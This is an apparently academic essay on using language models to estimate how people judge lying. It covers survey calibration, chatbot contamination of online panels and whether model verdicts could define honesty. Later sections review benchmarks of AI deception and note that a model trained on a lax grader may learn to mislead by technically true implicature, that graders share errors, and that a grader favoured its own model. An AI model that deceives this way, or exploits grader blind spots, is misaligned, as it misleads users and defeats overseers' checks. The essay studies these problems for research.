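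A researcher can treat the model's prediction as *r* extra respondents. Suppose 58 of 100 people say that Tessa lied about the electricity bill, and a model with *r* = 20 predicts 80%. The combined estimate is (100 × 58% + 20 × 80%) / 120, or about 62%. Averaged over many questions, this method is as accurate as polling 120 people, but on any one question it may be less accurate than the human answers alone. In older surveys, half of the best model's total squared error came from the tenth of questions it predicted worst. If a question about a disputed word like "lie" falls in that tenth, including the model's prediction will make a good estimate less accurate.

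Asking more models does little to reduce error. On the older surveys, all sixteen models combined were as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

Real answers to related questions helped much more. On a set of weekly polls, the best model was worth about 31 respondents on its own and about 50 when the prompt included the results for half of the survey. The gains were largest when the prompt included a result from the same group of similar questions, such as ratings of several politicians. Stories about lying also come in groups, so a researcher could give a model people's ratings of some deceptive implicatures before asking it about a new one. This might not work as well as it does with politicians. People rated "I own one car"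 much higher than "I believe that he has a girlfriend", so the first rating would be a poor guide to the second.

A researcher with only a few dozen stories should probably ask some people about every one. With the same total number of human answers, Bang and colleagues got better estimates by asking 50 people each question than by asking 100 people half the questions and having a model predict the answers to the rest.

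### Plain lies and disputed cases

A model's errors on stories about outright lies and plain truths may be very different from its errors on the stories that philosophers argue about. Calibrating the model on the clear stories takes only a few human answers per story, because people agree about them, but it may not correct the model's errors on the disputed ones.

Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 vignettes are outright lies or plain truths, on which the model and people agree, and the other 500 are deceptive implicatures, on which the model answers "lied" 14 percentage points more often than people do, the gap Shurakov reports for GPT-4. Across the whole set, the model's rate of "lied" answers is then 3.5 points too high. A researcher who checked only the plain cases would find no error to correct. If she checked a random sample of all 2,000 instead, she would get the overall average about right,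 but subtracting the same 3.5 points from the model's rate on the implicatures alone would still leave that rate more than ten points too high.

If her sample merely has too many plain cases, she can give the disputed ones more weight, but she can't do this for disputed cases she never sampled. Reweighting also works only if the model's errors on the sampled stories are like its errors on the stories she wants to know about. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows in simulations that a correction learned in some domains can be biased in a new one even with the right weights.

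A better plan is to put plain and disputed stories in separate groups, sample from both, and correct each group separately. Researchers should collect most of the human answers for the disputed group, where the model's errors are likely to vary most. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies this idea to individual questions, using past pairs of human and model answers to predict which new questions will need the most human data. Comparisons also need separate corrections. To learn how much truth matters in Karen's case, a researcher has to correct the model's answers about true and false statements separately, because applying the same correction to both would leave the difference between them unchanged.

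### Choosing the settings

A researcher using a model has to choose which model, the temperature, the persona details and whether to ask one question at a time. The wording also matters, as the insurance study showed. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much difference such choices make. He took 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He then simulated those people under 252 combinations of settings, using nine models.

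Among the real participants, the correlation between the two scales was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest was 0.24, from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 with detailed personas and questions asked one at a time. With the other settings unchanged, the correlation fell to 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each figure comes from at most 85 simulated people, and the human correlation is also imprecise (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45). Still, a researcher could have defended most of these settings and so reported almost any correlation in this range.

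No combination was best overall, because settings that reproduced one feature of the human data well often did badly on another. For instance, how closely a combination matched the spread of answers on one scale was almost unrelated to how closely it matched the spread on the other.

Cummins suggests that researchers run all the reasonable combinations of settings and show the full range of results. He also recommends preregistration, which means publicly recording a plan before carrying it out. In a study of lying, the plan could name the model, the prompt and the temperature, and list the combinations the researcher had already tried and rejected.

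Calibration also reduces the damage from a bad choice of settings. If she fixes the settings in advance, poor ones will make her estimate less precise but won't bias it. If she instead tries 252 combinations and keeps the one that best matches the 200 human verdicts, she would need a fresh sample of verdicts to correct its answers fairly, because she chose it for its fit to the first sample.

### When the human answers come from a chatbot

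All of this works only if people wrote the human answers themselves. Many researchers recruit participants online and pay them a small fee, and some of those participants ask a chatbot for help.

The best evidence on how often participants in online studies use AI to help them answer comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly with the same people's records from Prolific, a platform that recruits study participants. The participants had help from ChatGPT on 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, and the researchers detected no increase over time. While 68% of participants had used ChatGPT this way at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

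That is reassuring, but the true rate could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see help from other chatbots, which most of these people also used. It could also be lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably get more help from it than the average participant.

Chatbot use among survey participants depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers had no proof in individual cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

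Suppose 58% of people think Karen's true statement was a lie, and chatbots always answer that it was. If chatbots supply 1% of the answers to a survey about it, 58.4% of the answers will call it a lie. If they supply 80%, the figure will be 91.6%. This contamination is especially bad for calibration because it pulls the supposedly human answers towards the model's, so the correction shrinks and the model looks like a better informant than it is.

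Vignette surveys are also harder to protect from AI use than surveys that ask people to write. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended ones. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions were known to forbid AI. Agents that complete a whole survey by themselves are even harder to catch. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that existing methods identify them at close to chance, although combining clues from all of a respondent's answers helps.

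A researcher could avoid the problem by testing people in person or by using answers collected before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But published results from before then are the most likely to be in a model's training text.

### Piloting stories

Models need much less validation when researchers use them to improve a study that people will then take. In the tool described in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), 50 simulated participants with varied backgrounds answer a draft survey. Another model then reads the reasoning they produced before each answer and looks for questions that they understood differently. The simulated answers don't have to be accurate, because Hazra and colleagues argue that a question open to several incompatible readings is a bad question, whether people or models came up with the readings.

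The researchers compared the tool with six paid participants and a plain chatbot on a survey about AI-generated misinformation. The participants were asked to answer the survey and criticise its questions, though only some offered any criticism. The chatbot criticised the survey without simulating participants. Four of the researchers then rated each criticism from 0 to 3. The average was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the plain chatbot and 1.53 for the participants. The tool also found 49 worthwhile problems that the plain chatbot missed, and missed 11 that the chatbot found. The comparison covers only one survey, and the tool's critic was a newer version of Claude than the plain chatbot, so the simulated participants may not account for all of the tool's advantage.

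Testing stories on simulated readers first could be very useful for research on lying, where unclear materials have caused years of argument. Weissman and Terkourafi's stories didn't state the speaker's intention, and lie ratings rose when Wiegmann added it. Simulated readers might well have split over whether the speaker meant to deceive, and the experimenters could have fixed the stories before recruiting anyone. Checking a false alarm would have taken a few minutes. Agreement among the simulated readers, however, would have been weak evidence that the stories were clear, since models tend to give the same answer where people differ.

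Using a model to choose which effects to study is riskier. A researcher might try 50 versions of a story on a model and give people only the few that seem to change its verdict. Hullman and colleagues warn that many real effects in psychology are small, so even a slight bias in the model can produce a lot of false leads. The researcher could also miss an effect that people show and the model doesn't.

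Models can also help the researcher plan her study. Hullman and colleagues suggest using them to generate artificial data under different assumptions. For Karen's story, the researcher could ask for datasets in which the statement's truth lowers the share of people who say "lied" by 5, 15 or 35 points, and then check how many participants she would need to detect each difference. This use doesn't depend on the model's own answer about Karen.

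## What defining honesty partly by model usage would mean

In the methods above, people's answers are always the standard, and a model only helps to estimate them. A developer might want to go further and define honesty partly by what models call honest, because a model can judge thousands of answers before a researcher has recruited any participants. But this idea could mean three different things, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

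Take the hotel manager from the experiments on deceptive implicature. He owns four cars but tells a man who needs to borrow one "I own one car", which participants rated close to an outright lie. Now imagine a model that answers that he misled the man but didn't lie. (The model is invented. GPT-4 called such remarks lies more often than people did.)

| Proposal | What settles whether the manager lied | Result |
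|---|---|---|
| Models as evidence | How people use "lie" | He lied, and the model is wrong |
| Models as speakers | How people and models use "lie" | It depends on how much the model's usage counts |
| Models as graders | The model's verdict, for the purpose at hand | He didn't lie, whatever most people call it |

### Models as evidence

If models are only evidence of how people use the word, human usage alone determines what counts as a lie. Most researchers who give vignettes to models take this for granted. On this view, the invented model has made an error about the manager, and a researcher who finds the error can correct for it.

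The main advantage of using a calibrated model is that it can cover far more stories than a survey. It might also help with situations that people haven't thought about. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger "I can't see your booking", which is true because the airline cuts off the chatbot's access whenever someone asks for a refund. People may have no settled habit of calling this a lie or not, and if they don't, a language model's answer can't be evidence of one. The answer can still predict what people would say, and the researcher can test that prediction by asking them.

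Asking people also helps detect whether a developer's standard has influenced the model or the word's use has changed since the model was trained. Either would make the model's answers differ from those of a new sample of people. These problems become serious only if the researcher stops collecting human answers.

It is harder to answer someone who doubts that human usage should settle the definition at all. A philosopher who judges definitions by their purpose could accept that most people say the manager lied and still reserve "lie" for false statements. The invented model's answer would match her view but give her no extra reason to hold it.

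### Models as speakers

Whether "lie" covers the manager's remark depends on how English speakers use the word. If models are English speakers too, their usage is also evidence of what it means. It is then no longer obvious that the invented model made a mistake, because the meaning of "lie" may be changing.

This proposal works only if models mean something by their words. Millière and Buckner report that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller deny that models can do this, because a system trained only on text never encounters the connection between words and the world. On Bender and Koller's view, the invented model hasn't used the word "lie" in the relevant sense.

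Most of the replies that Millière and Buckner survey build on Kripke's theory that words refer through a chain of earlier uses. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this extends to models as long as they count as part of a linguistic community. That condition is exactly what the proposal needs someone to establish. Other philosophers concentrate on Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a word as others do:

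- Koch argues that a model's design can do the work of the intention, because developers build models to continue patterns of past use.
- Pepp drops the requirement, citing children and people who refer to things involuntarily.
- Lederman and Mahowald describe models as cultural technologies whose text takes its meaning from the human text in their training data.
- Borg thinks a model's words get their meaning by deferring to the linguistic community, even though the model lacks the understanding that an agent has.

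These accounts may well show that a model's words have meaning, but they are poor support for letting models help determine that meaning. They imply that a model's words get their meaning from human usage. If its "lie" means what English speakers mean by "lie", then its statement that the manager didn't lie is false, assuming human usage counts his remark as a lie. Similarly, a tourist who has just learned the word "biscuit" and applies it to a scone misuses the word without changing its meaning.

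Piantadosi and Hill offer a different account, which may suit "lie" better. They argue that meaning comes from a concept's place in a web of other concepts, and point out that "justice" is meaningful without having a clear referent. A model could have learned most of the connections between "lie" and "believe", "deceive" and "trust" from text. But Millière and Buckner note the well-known difficulty that if every connection contributes to meaning, any difference between two webs could change the meaning of everything in them. The invented model would then have a slightly different concept of lying, and its usage would be evidence about its own word "lie", not ours.

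The best support I can find in this debate for treating models as more than borrowers is that they can coin a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. Copying past use doesn't easily explain this. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting models with intentions if that best explains their behaviour, while Pepp suggests a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models represent the world internally, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

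Even if models are speakers, someone has to decide how much their usage counts. If each model counts as one speaker, a few hundred models make no difference to a language with more than a billion speakers. If every written use counts equally, they could make a large one. Suppose people describe remarks like the manager's as lies 80% of the time and models never do. If models write a share *s* of all such descriptions, the share that use "lie" is

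0.8 × (1 − *s*)

This share falls below half once models write more than 37.5% of the descriptions. A company with a popular chatbot could then narrow the meaning of "lie" by retraining the chatbot, perhaps just after customers had accused it of lying.

Newspapers and dictionaries also have far more influence than an ordinary speaker, as a defender could point out, but a newspaper changes what a word means only if its readers adopt the new use. Models can influence the language in the same way, and a survey of people would detect the change without counting models as speakers.

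There is some evidence that people pick up models' habits. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found a similar jump in the abstracts of biomedical papers. The abstracts are weaker evidence of a change in people's own habits, because many authors probably had a chatbot edit their text. Some speakers may also have read from scripts that a chatbot helped write.

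Saying "delve" more often is a change of style, though. For "lie", the important change would be in which remarks people call lies, and no study seems to have looked for that. A researcher could ask people about the hotel manager's story every few years and compare heavy users of chatbots with people who rarely use them. The ratings Wiegmann and colleagues published in 2022 would make a good baseline, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

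### Models as graders

Now suppose the manager has a chatbot that answers his messages, and its developer wants to know how often it lies. The developer has another model label the transcripts because there are thousands of them. Researchers who study deception in models already do this.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wanted to measure lying separately from ignorance. They define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention that someone accept it as true. Each of their 1,500 examples pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie with neutral questions that reveal its belief. They ask the neutral question three times, add two related questions if it has only two possible answers, and count the answer as a belief only if the replies are consistent.

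Asking a judge model directly whether a statement matched a belief proved unreliable, so Ren and colleagues have the judge fill in a blank twice, once from the answer under pressure and once from the neutral answers. A program then compares the results. For the manager's chatbot, the outcome would depend on which blank the judge had to fill in. If the blank is the number of cars he owns, the judge would probably fill in "one" for the statement and "four" for the belief, and the program would record a lie. If the blank is whether he has a car to spare, "I own one car" gives no clear answer, so the program would record an evasion.

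A model's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasions don't lower it. Ren and colleagues make clear that they intend to measure only explicit falsehoods. But a developer who trained a model to score well on the benchmark could end up with one that misleads people by implicature.

To check the judge, Ren and colleagues labelled each of its steps by hand for 150 examples. The verdicts based on their labels agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. This shows that the judge usually classifies answers as the researchers do, but not that most people would call the recorded lies lies, because the hand labels used the researchers' own definition. Judging errors could also explain small differences between models. The benchmark gives a lie rate of 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, a gap that could arise if the judge misread one model's style slightly more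 often than the other's.

### Six ways to classify one remark

Other researchers use different definitions. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (*Confidently Deceptive*, 2026) ask whether a response systematically misleads in service of some aim other than giving the user an accurate picture. Taylor and Bergen (*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, 2025) leave out intent because it is unclear whether models have any. They adapt a definition from animal research, which describes a bird that feigns injury as deceptive whatever its mental state. Wu, Du and colleagues (*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, 2025) require a deliberate attempt to deceive, which they infer from statistical patterns in a model's answers to logic puzzles. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (*Can LLMs Lie?*, 2025) count an untrue answer as a lie if the model knows the right one and the prompt has given it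 a reason to lie. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (*Used Car Salesbots?*, 2026) use a five-point scale for models that bargain with each other.

The last column of the table applies each definition to the manager's remark.

| Researchers | What they count | "I own one car" |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Lying: stating something other than what the model believes | A lie or an evasion, depending on the blank |
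| Huan and colleagues | Lying: an untrue answer from a model with a reason to lie | Not a lie, if the scorer accepts it as true |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Honesty, from 0 ("outright lies") to 4 (fully helpful) | 1, "misleading but technically true" |
| Asad and colleagues | Deception: misleading someone for an aim other than informing them | Deceptive |
| Wu, Du and colleagues | Deception: deliberately concealing or inventing facts to create or maintain a false belief | Deceptive, if deliberate |
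| Taylor and Bergen | Deception: conveying the opposite of the truth when this would help the model's task if someone believed it | Arguably deceptive, whatever the intent |

Researchers' measurements can be narrower than their definitions. Taylor and Bergen had models play simple games in which a model picks option A or B and sends the other player a message. They counted only messages that explicitly named the wrong option, so a remark like the manager's would not have counted.

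Miceli-Barone and colleagues come closest to testing a case like his. In their study, models played the buyer and seller of everyday goods such as rice and soap, each with a private price limit. In one negotiation, a seller that could accept as little as $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". A judge model that was given both limits scored the seller's honesty. Its scale puts a misleading truth in a different category from a lie, as most philosophers do.

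GPT-5.2 was the main judge. Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2 scored 640 of the same negotiations with the same instructions. GPT-5.2 gave sellers a 1 in about 78% of its judgments and a 0 in only 3%, while Fable gave a 0 in 25% and GLM in 13%. So the graders disagreed about where misleading ends and lying begins, even though they had the same written scale.

One of the researchers then scored 20 negotiations without seeing the models' scores and was stricter on average than any of the three. The researcher's scores matched Fable's exactly 56% of the time and GPT-5.2's 27% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher for typical negotiations, since the researchers chose 15 of the 20 because the models disagreed about them. One expert's scores also don't show what most people would call a lie. Agreement was much higher for comparisons between experiments. When GPT-5.2 and GLM each ranked sixteen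 experiments by average honesty, their rankings correlated at 0.98. A grader may therefore be reliable enough to show that one model is less honest than another, but not to measure how often either lies.

### What agreement figures show

Many studies report agreement between grader and people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

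Suppose a grader and a person agree on 86% of answers. If both call half of the answers lies, they would agree on 50% by chance, and κ is 0.72. If both call 80% of them lies, they would agree on 68% by chance, and κ is only 0.56.

| Study | Grader | What it labelled | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | GPT-4o mini | Which option a message named | 0.90 |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) | GPT-5.1 | Whether a statement was a lie | 0.82 |
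| *Lies We Can See* (2026) | Qwen3.6-27B | Deceptive behaviour in simulated social situations | 0.71 |

The grader with the highest figure, GPT-4o mini, didn't have to judge honesty. It only had to recognise whether a message said A or B, and the researchers compared this with the model's choice to work out whether the message was honest. In *Lies We Can See*, two people agreed with each other at 0.79, so the grader's 0.71 is not far below what another person would have achieved.

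*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* sets a sensible entry test for graders. A grader needs a κ of at least 0.70, and people may reject no more than 15% of the statements it labels as lies. It must meet both conditions on a development set and on a second set that people labelled after the researchers fixed the grading prompt. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests models on software work, more simply uses whichever of three candidate graders agreed best with people.

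These tests compare graders with annotators working from the researchers' instructions. If the researchers instruct annotators that a misleading truth isn't a lie, the annotators and the grader can agree perfectly about the manager even if most of the public disagrees with both.

### Applying a stated definition

A grader can apply a definition written by people instead of supplying its own. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen had GPT-4 do this as a way to test proposed definitions on many cases. Conceptual engineering is the deliberate design or revision of concepts. GPT-4 received a definition and a short description of something, wrote an argument about whether the definition applied, using only the definition, and then answered "positive" or "negative".

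Allen had GPT-4 apply three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", each to 100 entries from the public database Wikidata. Its answers agreed very closely with the database (κ between 0.92 and 0.96). Allen judged that 12 of the 18 disagreements were mistakes in the database, which GPT-4's written arguments had helped to reveal.

But the agreement is suspiciously high. One definition of "planet" requires a planet to orbit the Sun. The Sun has only eight planets, so GPT-4 should have rejected most of the 50 entries that the database listed as planets, but it rejected only one. The philosopher Sally Haslanger's definition of "woman" requires social subordination, which a short encyclopedia summary will rarely mention. GPT-4 was told to answer "negative" if there wasn't enough information, yet it accepted 48 of the 50 women. It seems to have used the ordinary meanings of these words, despite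 being told to use only the definition.

A grader of honesty could do the same. It might be instructed to count only false statements as lies and still label the manager's remark a lie, because that is how people use the word. To detect this, the researcher needs test cases where the written definition and ordinary usage differ. Outright lies and plain truths won't work, since almost every definition classifies them the same way.

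Allen's method rests on the philosopher Jennifer Nado's view that conceptual engineering is about how we should classify things, not what our words should mean. This is a good defence of graders, because a developer can have useful reasons to count one kind of answer and not another, and doesn't need the public's permission. But if a company announces that its chatbot lies in 1% of conversations, readers will assume that "lies" has its ordinary meaning. If the grader passed every remark like the manager's, the announcement will mislead them, even though it may be true.

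### When both models make the same mistake

A grader is less useful when it shares the tested model's mistakes. Suppose the manager's chatbot and the grader have both learned from similar text that a misleading truth is acceptable. The chatbot writes "I own one car", the grader passes it, and the chatbot gets a good score for honesty. If the developer then trains the chatbot on the grader's verdicts, the chatbot may learn to replace outright lies with misleading truths.

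Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the mathematics for two models that judge the same claims. In their study the models judged whether claims were true, but the formula also works for honesty. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of lies that each model would accept as honest, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

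*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of lies, the other accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% of lies are accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that share rises to about 2.5%, five times as many. At worst it is 5%, when the laxer model accepts every lie that the stricter one accepts.

Correlations of this kind are common, at least on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, particularly if they came from the same company.

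Using a grader from another company does not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

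Graders that work differently may also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that specialised decision models and language models agreed with each other more than with human labels. It suggests several possible causes, one of which is that all of the judges read too literally. That fault would be especially serious in a grader of honesty, because the manager's remark is acceptable only if read literally.

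Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A researcher could do the same with "the manager lied" and "the manager didn't lie". But if both models reject the first claim and accept the second, their answers are consistent, so the check finds nothing, and only people's answers could show that the models were wrong.

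### Could the grader's verdict be the standard?

Someone might respond that a grader can't be wrong about honesty if its verdict is what "honest" means for the purpose at hand. This definition has some advantages. Human judgments of the manager vary, whereas a fixed grader gives two laboratories a common measure. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, GPT-5.1 graded the 60 test items three times and changed its label on only one. A grader also gives an answer on new kinds of cases, such as the airline's chatbot, where a developer has to act before the public has formed a view.

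But a referee applies rules that other people wrote, and spectators can see when he misapplies them. If the grader's verdict is the standard, nobody can say it is wrong about the manager, and comparing its verdicts with people's no longer tests whether it is right. The developer can keep the benefits of a fixed grader by letting human judges overrule its verdicts.

The standard would also change whenever someone replaced the grader. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reuses the MASK benchmark but replaces its judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-5 mini to save money and time. This is reasonable if the judge is only a way to measure honesty, since researchers can regrade some old answers and check whether the results change. But if the judge's verdict defined honesty, the definition would have changed because another model was cheaper. Keeping the old grader isn't always possible, either. Taylor and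 Bergen had to leave Claude 3 Sonnet out of part of their analysis because it was no longer publicly available. A grader with publicly downloadable weights would avoid that problem.

Control is a harder problem, because a company that builds both the chatbot and the grader can influence the score through both. In the bargaining study, GPT-5.2 rated its own honesty as a seller about 0.3 points higher than Fable rated it, although it rated two other models lower than Fable did. Publishing the definition and using graders from several companies would help outsiders spot this kind of bias, even if the graders share some errors.

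The most useful safeguard is to have outsiders take a random sample of the answers the grader passed and ask people whether they are lies. Checking only the answers it labelled as lies would reveal false accusations but not missed lies. Suppose the grader passes 9,000 answers, and most people would call 270 of them lies. A random sample of 200 would contain about six of these, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely but enough to show the developer what kind of lie the grader misses.
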